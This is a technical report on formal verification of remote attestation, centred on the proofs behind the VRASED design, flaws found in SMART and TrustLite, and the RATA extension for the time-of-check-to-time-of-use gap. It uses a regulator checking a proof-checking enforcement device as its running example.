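# Formal verification of remote attestation protocols and architectures

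## What remote attestation claims and what can be proved about it

Remote attestation is a procedure by which a computer gives a distant party evidence about the software it is running. Organisations use it to decide whether a device may join a network, receive health records or obtain the key to an encrypted file. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a precisely stated property, normally using a computer to find or check the proof. Researchers have applied it to attestation because a flaw in a scheme can go unnoticed, and the distant party may keep receiving reassuring reports about a machine that an attacker controls.

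Some AI safety proposals call for hardware that sits between a computer and dangerous equipment and releases an action only if a proof-checking program accepts a formal proof that the action obeys a stated rule. This report calls such hardware an enforcement device. In this example, a certifying body has examined and approved one exact binary of the program, the certified checker, and published its fingerprint. A regulator in another city wants evidence that the device holds the certified checker and not an imitation that accepts every proof. The regulator cannot open the device and can only exchange messages with it, and the device's owner may have reasons to cheat.

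The device is the attester, and the regulator, which requests and judges the evidence, is the appraiser. Many papers call them the "prover" and "verifier" instead, but these terms are easy to confuse with proof checkers and verification tools.

### The exchange

Most schemes follow a challenge-response pattern. *VRASED* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2019), a paper about an attestation design for very small devices, breaks the pattern into four steps. *Reference Interaction Models for Remote Attestation Procedures* (Birkholz, Eckel and colleagues, 2026), a working draft of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describes much the same sequence in more detail.

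1. The appraiser sends a challenge containing a nonce, a random number that nobody could have guessed beforehand. The challenge may also name the part of memory to measure.
2. The attester computes a measurement, which is a short fingerprint of the memory in question.
3. The attester uses a secret key to bind the measurement to the nonce, and sends the result. This message is the evidence.
4. The appraiser checks that the right key produced the evidence and that the nonce matches, then compares the measurement with the values its policy accepts.

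Suppose the regulator sends the nonce 4821. The checker on the enforcement device has the fingerprint c41e (real values are far longer), so the device signs the pair (4821, c41e) and returns it. The regulator accepts because the signature is valid, 4821 is the nonce it just sent, and c41e is on the certifying body's list.

On Tuesday the owner swaps in an imitation checker with the fingerprint 90b7, and the regulator sends a new nonce, 6350. An accurate report of (6350, 90b7) would expose the swap, so the owner resends Monday's message. Its signature is still valid and its fingerprint, c41e, is still on the list, but it contains Monday's nonce, 4821, so the regulator rejects it. D'Onghia and Lioy (2026), in *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing*, say the nonce is there to stop an attacker from sending evidence from before the compromise.

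A matching nonce shows that the attester signed the evidence after the appraiser chose the nonce, but not that it took the measurements after that. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, call the timing "rough" partly because a device may take its measurements at boot, store them and sign them much later. The software can also change as soon as the attester has sent the evidence. A nonce alone therefore does not rule out changes during the interval between measuring code and relying on it, which is called the TOCTOU ("time of check to time of use") gap.

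### Roles

The IETF published the 2023 architecture as RFC 9334, and its names for the parties have become the common reference. The RFC distinguishes more roles than just "attester" and "appraiser".

| Role in the IETF architecture | What it does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence | The enforcement device |
| Verifier | Appraises evidence and issues a result | The regulator's appraisal server |
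| Relying Party | Acts on the result | The regulator's licensing office |
| Endorser | Vouches for the device's ability to measure and sign | The chip manufacturer |
| Reference Value Provider | Supplies the measurements of acceptable software | The body that certified the checker |
| Verifier Owner and Relying Party Owner | Set the policies for judging evidence and results | The regulator's administrators |

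"Attester" means the same thing in both vocabularies. "Appraiser" covers both the Verifier and the Relying Party, which the architecture allows to share one machine. When they are separate, the Verifier's result becomes a second message that needs its own protection. An attester could keep a favourable result and present it later, so the licensing office has to check how old the result is as well as who issued it.

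The architecture also splits the attester into an attesting environment, which measures and signs, and a target environment, which is measured. In the example, the target is the checker and whatever else runs beside it. Birkholz and colleagues require enough isolation between the two environments that the target cannot forge evidence about itself, and much of the hardware verification in this field tries to prove that such isolation holds.

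One of their use cases is similar to the running example of the enforcement device, except that the gatekeeper checks evidence instead of supplying it. A controller for a power grid or a chemical plant accepts commands only from a requester that has passed attestation.

### Hashes, keys and the TPM

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, and it should be infeasible to find two inputs that give the same value. Computing a hash requires no secret, so anyone with a copy of the certified checker can compute its hash, and the hash alone would be worthless as evidence.

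A message authentication code (MAC) is a keyed hash that can be computed only with a secret key, which the attester and appraiser share. In the simplest scheme, the attester computes MAC(*K*, nonce ‖ memory), where *K* is the key and ‖ joins data end to end, and the appraiser repeats the calculation on the memory contents it expects. A digital signature uses a pair of keys instead. The attester signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which can't be used to forge signatures.

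Larger machines usually keep the key in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that stores keys and measurements and signs reports about them. The Trusted Computing Group defines the TPM in its *TPM 2.0 Library* specification, which reached version 185 in March 2026. In *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay (2024) explain how routers and switches use a TPM, and their account applies to most TPM-based attestation.

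A TPM has between eight and 24 measurement registers, each large enough for one hash. Software cannot write a chosen value into a register. It can only extend the register with a new measurement *m*:

new value = Hash(old value ‖ *m*)

After several extensions, the register holds a hash that depends on every measurement since the last reset and on their order. The device also keeps an ordinary log of the individual measurements. The appraiser recomputes the hash chain from the log, compares the result with the register, and can then look up each entry in its list of approved software. Malware can rewrite the log, but it cannot make the register match the altered log.

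The TPM records what other components send it and does not inspect the machine itself, so each stage of the boot sequence measures the next before starting it. Nothing measures the first stage, and Fedorkow and colleagues state that the appraiser must assume the first measurement is correct. A remote regulator needs the record that this process, called measured boot, produces. D'Onghia and Lioy explain that measured boot lets a machine start even when a component lacks a valid signature, whereas secure boot halts it.

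To produce a quote, the TPM signs its register values together with the appraiser's nonce, using an attestation key whose private half never leaves the TPM. The appraiser uses a manufacturer endorsement, typically a certificate, to confirm that the matching public key belongs to a genuine device. The regulator's confidence in the checker thus rests on a chain in which the manufacturer's root key authenticates the attestation key, the attestation key authenticates the quote, the quote authenticates the log, and the log records the hash of the checker.

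### Properties a scheme may claim

Authors often describe a scheme as "secure" when they mean one or two of six different properties.

Authenticity means that the evidence came from the device in question and that nobody altered it on the way. Evidence can easily meet only one of these conditions. Fedorkow and colleagues describe a compromised device that has a valid identity of its own but submits a quote from a healthy machine. The quote's signature verifies, but the quote describes the wrong device. To prevent this, they propose that the manufacturer issue two certificates with the same serial number, one for the key that identifies the device on the connection and one for the attestation key.

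Freshness means that the evidence answers the present challenge, as in the Monday and Tuesday example.

Attestation soundness means that the report reflects the whole measured memory as it stood when measurement began. Hashing takes time, and malware that can run in the meantime can avoid detection by moving. It can sit in the second half of memory while the attester hashes the first, then copy itself into the first half and restore the original contents of the second before that half is hashed. The attester reads every byte correctly and still reports a clean memory, though the memory was never clean during the measurement.

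Key secrecy means that nothing outside the attestation code obtains the secret key. The other guarantees depend on it, because an attacker who has the key can answer any future nonce with whatever measurement the appraiser expects.

Anonymity means that the evidence shows a genuine device produced it without revealing which one. Schemes with this property are usually called direct anonymous attestation (DAA). The regulator in the example would probably not want anonymity, since a licence applies to a particular box, but owners of phones and laptops have more reason to want it.

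Execution is the property closest to the regulator's concern. Authentic, fresh and sound evidence shows that the certified checker was in memory, but not that it ran on the proof in question or that its verdict affected whether the action was released. A proof of execution is evidence that specific code ran to completion and produced a specific output, and it requires additional mechanisms.

None of the six implies that the software is good. Fedorkow and colleagues leave the device's owner to determine whether a correctly identified package is the right one for the job. If the certified checker has a bug that lets it accept a false proof, perfect attestation will correctly identify the checker but will not detect the bug.

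### Adversaries

A security property means little without a stated adversary. The weakest adversary in common use controls only the network. It can read, block, alter, replay and redirect messages, but the attester's software behaves as intended.

A much stronger adversary has taken over the attester's software. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues assume it can change any writable memory, read anything that hardware does not specifically protect, and move malware to avoid detection. It can also command the direct memory access controllers, which read and write memory without going through the processor. The defender can rely only on code in read-only memory and whatever the hardware enforces.

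Cloud computing has its own version of this adversary. The attester is an enclave, a region of code and data that the processor isolates from all other software, or a whole virtual machine with similar protection. Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMee*, allow the cloud provider to control the operating system, the network and the layer that runs the virtual machines. They assume that nobody can make the hardware sign a false measurement. This is a reasonable starting point for their work, which concerns the appraiser's software, but an attack on the hardware would try to break that assumption.

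That software may not be trustworthy either. It parses data that an attacker may have written, and Sadri Sinaki and colleagues point out that existing appraisal tools do this with large libraries written in languages that do not prevent memory errors. Most models of attestation nonetheless treat the appraiser as honest and uncompromised.

An adversary with physical access to the device can open the chip, cause errors by disturbing the power supply or clock, or infer keys from power consumption. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues place such attacks out of scope. A cruder attack may also work. According to Fedorkow and colleagues, if an attacker moves a TPM with genuine credentials into a counterfeit device, the appraiser may be unable to tell the difference. Birkholz and colleagues note that some organisations respond by trusting only devices on their own premises. The regulator cannot do this,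 because the enforcement device is kept on the premises of the party with the most reason to tamper with it.

### Kinds of evidence

In model checking, an engineer describes the system as a finite set of states with rules for moving between them, and a program examines every state that the system can reach. The property to be checked is a formula in temporal logic, which adds notions such as "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. A typical property would be that the device resets whenever software outside the attestation code tries to read the key. The result covers every possible run of the model, but it applies to a chip only if the chip behaves as the model does. Because the number of states grows very fast with the size of a design, engineers tend to check small components one at a time.

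Theorem proving does not need a finite model. A person states definitions and axioms in a formal language and builds a proof, often with considerable automation, while a program checks each step. The method can also combine results about separate parts into one about the whole system, as De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues do. The proof's value depends on the axioms and on whether the theorem means what its readers think it does. One of the seven axioms that De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues list is that the compiler preserves the meaning of the verified source code when it produces machine code.

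Symbolic analysis examines a protocol's messages. It treats cryptographic operations as perfect, so that only someone who holds the key can produce a signature and a hash never collides, and it gives the adversary full control of the network. A tool then searches for any sequence of messages that breaks the stated property. The method is good at finding replays and identity mix-ups, such as one device passing off another's quote as its own. Because it assumes perfect cryptography, it cannot find attacks that exploit weak cryptography. For example, the older TPM 1.2 relies on SHA-1, a hash function for which researchers have found collisions, and Fedorkow and colleagues warn that an implant with the same hash as an approved program would escape detection.

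A computational proof defines a game in which an adversary with realistic computing power may collect reports, receives a new challenge, and wins by producing a valid report of memory contents that the device did not have. The proof shows that any adversary who wins with more than negligible probability could also break a stated assumption, for instance by forging a standard MAC. If that assumption is false, the guarantee no longer holds. D'Onghia and Lioy stress that a large quantum computer would break the signature schemes now common in attestation, while hash functions would lose only part of their strength. Computational proofs also usually assume a key that the adversary does not know, so they do not cover key leaks through the hardware.

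In an attack study, researchers take a real device, or a published design with its proof, and try to make it produce a false report. They do not need a complete model of the hardware, so they can find failures that no one thought to model. A successful attack refutes the security claim for that target, provided the attackers had no more access than the claim allows. It often also exposes a model-implementation gap, a difference between the system a proof describes and the system someone built. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because the result depends on the team's skill, time and equipment, and on whether the unit they tested resembles the ones in use.

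## Model-checked hardware: the VRASED design

VRASED (Verifiable Remote Attestation for Simple Embedded Devices) is an attestation design for very small computers. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues published it in 2019 and believed it was the first formally verified attestation scheme. They built it for the MSP430, a family of cheap, low-power Texas Instruments microcontrollers used in products such as cars and utility meters. An MSP430 has one processor core, can address about 64 KB of memory and often runs without an operating system. It has no TPM. El Defrawy, Francillon and colleagues point out in *SMART*, a 2012 paper on an earlier design for the same class of chip, that a TPM costs about as much as a low-end microcontroller.

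Without a TPM, the chip needs another way to protect its secret key. VRASED computes the measurement in ordinary software, which keeps the hardware cheap, and adds a small circuit that prevents all other software from accessing the key.

### The attestation code and the monitor

The attestation code and the master key *K* are in read-only memory (ROM), so malware cannot change either. The appraiser has a copy of *K*. When a challenge arrives, the attestation code does the following:

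1. It copies *K* into a stack, a region of working memory, that the design reserves for it.
2. It computes the HMAC of the challenge under *K*. HMAC is a standard way to build a MAC from a hash function, here SHA-256. The output is a fresh key for this challenge only.
3. It computes the HMAC of the measured memory under the fresh key.
4. It writes the result over the challenge, and ordinary software sends it to the appraiser.

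The evidence is therefore

HMAC(KDF(*K*, *Chal*), *M*)

where *Chal* is the challenge, *M* is the content of the measured memory, and KDF is the key derivation function in step 2. VRASED thus mixes the nonce into the key instead of hashing it together with the memory, and the effect on replay is the same.

The circuit, which De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues call the hardware module, is a monitor that reads seven signals from the processor and compares them with the boundaries of four memory regions (CR, KR, XS and MR in the table below). The table also lists the measured region, AR, which appears in the definitions of soundness and security but in none of the monitor's rules.

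| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| PC | Program counter: the address of the instruction now executing |
| irq | On when an interrupt occurs |
| Ren, Wen | On when the processor reads or writes memory |
| Daddr | The address that the processor reads or writes |
| DMAen, DMAaddr | Whether a direct memory access (DMA) controller is active, and the address it accesses |
| CR | The ROM region with the attestation code, from its first instruction, CRmin, to its last, CRmax |
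| KR | The ROM region with the master key |
| XS | The reserved stack |
| MR | The region that holds the challenge and later the result |
| AR | The region to be measured |

The monitor's only output is a wire called *reset*. When the monitor detects a forbidden combination of signals, it sets the wire to 1 and the chip restarts before the next instruction. The monitor does not identify the offending program or repair the damage. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues argue that these resets give malware no new power, since malware on an unmodified MSP430 can already force a reset by causing a software fault.

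*Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2018), an extended version of the paper, derives what the monitor must enforce from seven requirements. Three protect the key: only the attestation code may read it, no trace of it may remain where other software can read it, and a reset must not expose it. The other four require the attestation code to compute the right function, never change, run without interruption, and always run from its first instruction to its last. Storing the code in ROM keeps it from changing, and a verified cryptographic library ensures that it computes the right function. The monitor enforces the other five requirements.

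### Rules in temporal logic

The designers wrote each of the monitor's duties as a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL). LTL takes the usual connectives, ∧ (and), ∨ (or), ¬ (not) and → (implies), and adds operators that refer to later states of the system:

- **X** φ: φ holds in the next state.
- **F** φ: φ holds in some future state.
- **G** φ: φ holds in every future state.
- φ **U** ψ: ψ holds in some future state, and φ holds in every state until then.

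The rule that protects the key is

**G** { ¬(PC ∈ CR) ∧ Ren ∧ (Daddr ∈ KR) → reset }

The chip resets whenever the processor reads from the key region while executing an instruction outside the attestation code.

A state machine with two states, Run and Reset, implements this rule. It starts in Run and moves to Reset when all three conditions hold. It returns to Run when the program counter reaches zero, which means the chip has finished restarting.

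Suppose the key occupies hexadecimal addresses 6A00 to 6A3F and the attestation code occupies A000 to B193. Malware at E120 tries to read the first byte of the key.

| Moment | PC | Ren | Daddr | State machine | reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware does some arithmetic | E11E | 0 | none | Run | 0 |
| Malware reads the key | E120 | 1 | 6A00 | Run to Reset | 1 |
| Chip is restarting | not yet 0 | 0 | none | Reset | 1 |
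| Chip has restarted | 0000 | 0 | none | Reset to Run | 0 |

The malware's read may load a byte of the key into a register, but the malware cannot use it, because the chip restarts before the malware's next instruction and the restart sets every register to zero. When the attestation code reads the same address, PC lies between A000 and B193, so the first condition is false and the machine stays in Run.

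The formula requires a reset after a forbidden read but does not prohibit resets at other times, and the same is true of the monitor's other rules. A chip stuck permanently in reset would therefore satisfy all of them. The rules guarantee that the device does not produce false evidence, but not that it produces any evidence at all.

### Entry, exit, interrupts and memory

The monitor keeps other software away from the key, and it has nine more rules to stop malware from misusing the attestation code, which is allowed to read the key. In return-oriented programming, an attacker builds a new program by jumping between fragments of code already on the device. A jump into the middle of the attestation code might skip the instructions that choose the memory to measure and still run those that use the key.

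| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Exit | **G** { ¬reset ∧ (PC ∈ CR) ∧ ¬(**X**(PC) ∈ CR) → PC = CRmax ∨ **X**(reset) } |
| Entry | **G** { ¬reset ∧ ¬(PC ∈ CR) ∧ (**X**(PC) ∈ CR) → **X**(PC) = CRmin ∨ **X**(reset) } |
| Interrupts | **G** { irq ∧ (PC ∈ CR) → reset } |
| Stack access | **G** { ¬(PC ∈ CR) ∧ (Ren ∨ Wen) ∧ (Daddr ∈ XS) → reset } |
| Writes | **G** { (PC ∈ CR) ∧ Wen ∧ ¬(Daddr ∈ XS) ∧ ¬(Daddr ∈ MR) → reset } |
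| DMA and key | **G** { DMAen ∧ (DMAaddr ∈ KR) → reset } |
| DMA and stack | **G** { DMAen ∧ (DMAaddr ∈ XS) → reset } |
| DMA during attestation | **G** { (PC ∈ CR) ∧ DMAen → reset } |
| Length of reset | **G** { reset → (reset **U** PC = 0) ∨ **G**(reset) } |

Under the exit rule, if the program counter is in the attestation code now and outside it in the next state, then either the processor has just executed the code's last instruction or the chip resets. Likewise, the entry rule lets execution enter the code only at its first instruction. One state machine enforces both rules and the interrupt rule. Its five states are "outside the code", "at the first instruction", "in the middle", "at the last instruction" and "Reset", and the only path from "outside the code" to "in the middle" passes through "at the first instruction".

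An interrupt makes the processor drop its current task and run other code. During attestation, that code could look for intermediate values in the registers, or move malware from memory not yet hashed into memory already hashed. The interrupt rule resets the chip in either case.

The stack rule protects data that the HMAC program leaves in memory. The program does not erase its working memory when it finishes, because erasure takes time and operating systems normally prevent programs from reading each other's memory. An MSP430 without an operating system lacks this protection, so malware could search the remaining data for pieces of the key. VRASED keeps this data in a stack reserved for the attestation code and resets the chip if any other code accesses that stack. The data remains there, even after a reset in the middle of an attestation, but no other software can read it. The rule on writes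 prevents the attestation code from writing anywhere except the stack and the result region.

A DMA controller accesses memory over its own wires, so a monitor that checked only Daddr would miss those accesses. Malware could use the controller to copy the key, or to delete itself while the attestation code was hashing another part of memory. Two of the DMA rules keep the controller away from the key and the stack at all times, and the third forbids any DMA activity during attestation.

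The last rule in the table keeps the reset signal on until the program counter reaches zero. A restart can take several clock cycles, and if the signal ended early, parts of the key might remain in registers.

Each group of rules has its own state machine, and a logical OR combines the machines' reset signals, so the chip restarts when any machine detects a violation.

### Defining soundness and security

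The rules describe what the monitor does. An appraiser wants to know something about the evidence, and De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues give two definitions for this purpose. The first is their version of attestation soundness. It connects two states of the device:

- *start*: AR = *M* ∧ MR = *Chal* ∧ PC = CRmin
- *finish*: MR = HMAC(KDF(*K*, *Chal*), *M*) ∧ PC = CRmax

The definition is then

**G** { *start* ∧ (¬reset **U** PC = CRmax) → **F** *finish* }

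Suppose the attestation code is at its first instruction, the measured region contains *M*, the challenge is *Chal*, and no reset occurs before the last instruction. The code then eventually reaches its last instruction, at which point the result region holds the HMAC of *M* under the key for *Chal*. Since *M* is the region's content at the first instruction, the result must reflect the whole region at that moment, however long the hashing takes.

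The idea comes from *Temporal Consistency of Integrity-Ensuring Computations and Applications to Embedded Systems Security*, by Carpent, Eldefrawy and colleagues. They call a result *R* consistent with memory at time *t* if *R* = *F*(*M* at time *t*), where *F* is the hash or MAC, and show that the choice of *t* determines which malware can escape. A result consistent with any moment during the measurement catches malware that moves around to stay on the device. Catching malware that erases itself after the measurement begins requires consistency with the starting moment, which VRASED uses.

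The formula is slightly looser than its explanation in words. **F** requires the correct value to be present at some future arrival at the last instruction, but not necessarily the first, so a device that gave a wrong answer once and the right answer on a later run could satisfy the formula. VRASED does not behave this way because its verified HMAC program returns the right answer on every call.

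The second definition is a game that covers deliberate forgery. Let *l* be the length in bits of the key, the challenge and the result.

1. **Setup.** The adversary may run the attestation code as often as it likes and may change the measured memory between runs. It does not know *K*.
2. **Challenge.** The adversary receives a random challenge *Chal* ∈ {0,1}^*l* and may continue to run the attestation code.
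3. **Response.** The adversary outputs a pair (*M*, σ). It may have invented σ or obtained it by running the attestation code at some time *t*.
4. **Result.** The adversary wins if σ = HMAC(KDF(*K*, *Chal*), *M*) and *M* ≠ AR(*t*), where AR(*t*) is the content of the measured memory at time *t*.

The scheme is secure if every adversary with realistic (polynomial) computing time has at most a negligible probability of winning, meaning one that falls faster than 1/*l*, 1/*l*² or any higher power of 1/*l* as *l* grows.

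The adversary may choose any *M*. A real attacker has a harder task because the appraiser accepts only a few approved values of *M*, so the definition is stricter in this respect than practice requires.

The security definition is lenient about timing, because the winning condition compares *M* only with the memory at time *t*, when the attestation code ran. Ordinary software, which may be malicious, receives the challenge and decides when to start the attestation code, so malware could restore the approved program, run the attestation code, and return after the measurement. This would not count as winning the game, because *M* was in memory at time *t*. VRASED alone therefore does not close the TOCTOU gap, although later designs extend it to do so.

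### How the proof fits together

The designers wrote each state machine both in Verilog, a language for specifying circuits, and in the input language of NuSMV, a model checker. NuSMV examined every reachable state of each machine and confirmed that the machine obeyed its rules. The designers then joined the Verilog modules, translated the combined circuit automatically with Verilog2SMV, and had NuSMV check all ten rules again. This second check rules out human error in copying a state machine from one language to the other.

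The HMAC program comes from HACL*, a cryptographic library written and verified in F*, a programming language with built-in support for proofs. The proofs show that the program computes the standard HMAC function on every input, never accesses memory out of bounds, and follows a sequence of steps that does not depend on the key. A tool then translates the F* program into C.

F* does not express its results in temporal logic, so De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues converted the correctness guarantee by hand. Their version assumes that during the run no reset or interrupt occurs and that the attestation code, the key and the measured memory stay the same. Under those conditions, the code ends with the correct HMAC in the result region. To prove soundness, they had to show that VRASED always meets the conditions:

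- The attestation code and the key cannot change, because they are in ROM.
- The interrupt rule turns any interrupt during the run into a reset, and the soundness definition covers only runs without a reset.
- The measured memory cannot change. The exit rule keeps the processor in the attestation code until the end, the rule on writes confines that code to the stack and the result region, neither of which overlaps the measured memory, and the third DMA rule keeps the DMA controller inactive.

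Spot, a software library that can test whether one temporal formula implies another, checked this deduction. It works on the logical form of the formulas and does not compute hashes.

Spot also checked that the rules on key access, stack access, writes and DMA together imply that software outside the attestation code cannot read the key, or anything the attestation code writes outside the result region. The key might still leak through registers or the result region, and the paper rules out both with written arguments. Nothing leaks through registers, provided that the compiled code clears them before it returns. The result region is safe because the attestation code always runs to its end and leaves a finished HMAC there, which does not disclose its key.

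The final step reduces VRASED's security to the unforgeability of HMAC. An adversary that could win the security game with more than negligible probability would produce a valid HMAC for some *M* that the device did not measure, which would be a forgery of HMAC itself. Cryptographers believe that HMAC cannot be forged, so no such adversary should exist.

The reduction treats the derived key as indistinguishable from a random one, which De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues justify by noting that the derivation is an HMAC computation. But their theorem assumes only that HMAC is an unforgeable MAC, and such a MAC can still have outputs that are easy to tell from random strings. For instance, adding a fixed zero to the end of every output makes the outputs recognizable without helping a forger. The proof therefore needs the stronger assumption that HMAC outputs look random. Cryptographers commonly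 make this assumption about HMAC with SHA-256, so the omission probably has no practical effect, but a machine-checked reduction would have exposed it.

| Link in the argument | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The monitor's circuit obeys its ten rules | Machine check (NuSMV) |
| The HMAC program computes HMAC | Machine check (F*, in HACL*) |
| The F* guarantee has the temporal form that the proof uses | Manual translation |
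| The rules and the HMAC guarantee imply soundness | Machine check (Spot) |
| Other software cannot read the key or the attestation code's working memory | Machine check (Spot) |
| Registers and the result region do not leak the key | Written argument |
| Forging evidence would require forging HMAC | Written proof |
| The processor and compiler behave as the model requires | Assumption |

If a manual link contains an error, the conclusion could be false even if every machine check passes. The translation from F* seems the most important of these links, because all the temporal logic's assumptions about HMAC come from one handwritten formula. That formula is short enough for a reader to compare with the original.

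### Axioms

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues did not verify the MSP430 processor or the compiler. They state seven axioms about them instead.

| Axiom | Content |
|---|---|
| A1, program counter | PC always holds the address of the instruction now executing |
| A2, memory address | When the processor reads or writes memory, Daddr holds the address and Ren or Wen is on |
| A3, DMA | When a DMA controller accesses memory, DMAaddr holds the address and DMAen is on; the controller cannot access memory while DMAen is off |
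| A4, reset | A successful reset sets all registers, including PC, to zero before software resumes, and software cannot modify the reset routine |
| A5, interrupts | Every interrupt turns on irq |
| A6, register clean-up | A function cleans every register it has used before it returns |
| A7, meaning preserved | The machine code for HMAC computes the same function as the verified C program |

The first five assumptions relate the monitor's signals to the chip's behavior. In the example with the malware at E120, the monitor detects the read only because PC holds E120 (A1) and because Ren and Daddr reflect the access (A2), and the malware loses the stolen byte only because the reset clears the registers (A4). If the processor could read memory without turning on Ren, the key would leak even though NuSMV's result would still be correct.

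The paper states without proof that OpenMSP430, the open-source version of the processor used in the prototype, satisfies A1 to A5. A6 and A7 are based on the compiler's specification. Formally verified C compilers exist, and CompCert is the best known, but none produced code for the MSP430 or similar chips when De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues were writing.

Protection against timing attacks requires an assumption beyond the seven. HACL*'s proof that the program's steps do not depend on the key covers only the source code, so the paper assumes that the compiler and the chip preserve this property. If they did not, malware might learn about the key by measuring how long attestation takes.

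The proof does not cover physical attacks. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues treat protection against them as a separate problem, which a manufacturer could address by adding standard tamper-resistant features.

The code that prepares the chip for attestation is also outside the verified design. An application has to turn off interrupts and switch to the reserved stack before it calls the attestation code. VRASED includes a wrapper function that does this, but the wrapper is in ordinary memory, where malware can alter it. Faulty preparation may crash the application or reset the chip, but it cannot produce a false result, because the monitor applies the same rules to any software that makes the call.

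### Costs

NuSMV checked the whole monitor in 0.28 seconds, using 13.6 MB of memory on a desktop computer. The individual state machines took between 0.02 and 0.05 seconds each. Checking was fast because the model contains only the monitor and treats the processor as a source of signals. Verifying the processor too would have removed some of the axioms, but the processor's state space is far larger.

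De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues prototyped the modified processor on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can configure after manufacture. FPGA designs consist mainly of lookup tables, which compute logical functions, and registers, which store bits.

| Resource | Unmodified chip | With VRASED | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup tables | 1,842 | 1,964 | 122 (6.6%) |
| Registers | 684 | 721 | 37 (5.4%) |
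| Lines of Verilog | 4,034 | 4,621 | 587 (about 15%) |
| ROM for attestation | 0 | about 4.5 KB | about 4.5 KB |
| Reserved stack | 0 | 2,332 bytes | 2,332 bytes |

The HMAC program takes up 96% of the ROM. The reserved stack uses only 3.5% of the address space, but an MSP430 may have as little as 4 KB of working memory, and on such a chip the stack would take more than half of it.

The designers therefore considered alternatives without a reserved stack. One runs the HMAC program a second time on the same data, with a constant in place of the key. The program stores its variables in the same places whenever its inputs are the same size, so the second run overwrites everything the first left behind. This version frees the 2,332 bytes but doubles the running time, and the hardware must erase all working memory at startup in case a reset interrupts the first run.

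The standard version takes about 3.6 million clock cycles to attest 4 KB, or 450 milliseconds at 8 MHz. The time grows in proportion to the memory measured, so 64 KB would take roughly seven seconds. On the same class of chip, SMART, which also computes its MAC in software, needs 9.2 million cycles for 4 KB, while Sancus, which does the whole computation in hardware, needs 1.3 million. However, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues found that Sancus adds 12 times as many lookup tables and 22 times as many registers as VRASED does.

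The device can do nothing else during attestation, since any interrupt resets it. In *Reconciling Remote Attestation and Safety-Critical Operation on Simple IoT Devices*, Carpent, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2018) illustrate the danger with a fire alarm that reads its temperature sensor every second. On the more powerful single-board computer they tested, measuring 1 GB without interruption would take about seven seconds, and a fire that broke out just after the start would go unnoticed until the measurement ended.

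An attacker could exploit this by sending a stream of fake attestation requests. An optional version of VRASED guards against them by authenticating the appraiser. The appraiser attaches an HMAC of the challenge, and the attestation code rejects any challenge that has a wrong HMAC or is not greater than the last one accepted. The code stores the last accepted challenge in writable memory that survives a restart, and two more rules keep other software and DMA from changing it. *CASU* (2022), a design for secure software updates, uses VRASED to check an update request before installing the new program.

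### Flaws in SMART and TrustLite

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues report that trying to state exact requirements exposed a problem in SMART. Like VRASED, SMART keeps its attestation code in ROM, restricts the key to that code, and resets the chip when execution enters or leaves the code at the wrong place. The code starts by turning off interrupts, but the instruction takes effect after a short delay, and an interrupt during that delay could let malware get at the key. According to De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, SMART's designers assumed there was no delay. VRASED's interrupt rule does not depend on whether software has turned interrupts off, because the monitor watches irq directly.

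The severity of the flaw is unclear. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues describe it in a single sentence and do not demonstrate an attack. El Defrawy and colleagues had written that turning off interrupts was redundant for security, because SMART's entry and exit checks would reset the chip if an interrupt took the processor out of the attestation code. They turned interrupts off to avoid such resets. If the checks work as they describe, an interrupt during the delay causes a restart and reveals no key. But they also assume that the adversary cannot interrupt the code in ROM, call their security argument informal, and leave formal verification for later. The finding shows that SMART's published argument relied on an assumption about interrupts that nobody had checked, but it does not establish that an attacker could extract a key from a SMART chip.

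TrustLite, a design for slightly larger devices, permits interrupts during attestation so that urgent tasks can run. Memory can therefore change while the attestation code is hashing it. Carpent and colleagues explain that malware can interrupt the measurement, move into memory that the code has already hashed, and escape detection. TrustLite fails VRASED's definition of soundness, which requires the result to match the memory's content at the attestation code's first instruction.

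Carpent and colleagues published this weakness before the VRASED paper appeared at a conference, and De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues cite them for it, so model checking did not discover it. The formal definition made it possible to say exactly which guarantee TrustLite lacks. Unlike TrustLite, SMART keeps memory constant during measurement, but Carpent and colleagues call this a coincidence because SMART's designers prohibited interruptions to protect the key and ensure the code ran from beginning to end.

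## Proofs that close the gap between measuring code and running it

A correct VRASED report shows what the measured memory held when the attestation code started, but not what it held earlier or whether the processor ever ran the code in it. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the first limit with sensors that measure a city's electricity use. In this example, malware replaces a sensor's program, sends false readings, and reinstalls the approved program just before the next attestation.

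Measuring more often can help, but it uses a lot of processor time. Suppose malware needs a million clock cycles to infect the device, do its work and disappear. To catch it every time, the device must start a new measurement before its application has run for a million cycles. VRASED takes 3.6 million cycles to measure 4 KB, so the application would get less than 22% of the processor's time. Malware that only has to switch one output might need far fewer cycles.

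### RATA: a record of the last change

RATA (Remote Attestation with TOCTOU Avoidance) extends VRASED with a circuit that records when program memory last changed. The record, called LMT (latest modification time), is inside the measured region AR, so the HMAC covers it.

One version is for chips with a reliable clock that agrees with the appraiser's. Its circuit enforces two rules, in which Mod(*R*) means that the processor or a DMA controller writes to region *R*:

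- **G** { Mod(LMT) → reset }
- **G** { Mod(AR) ↔ set_LMT }

The first mechanism restarts the chip if software tries to alter LMT, the recorded time of the last change to program memory. The second copies the current time into LMT whenever program memory changes, and only then. To check that the memory has not changed since a chosen time *t*₀, the appraiser accepts a report if LMT is earlier than *t*₀ and the HMAC matches the approved memory with the LMT value included.

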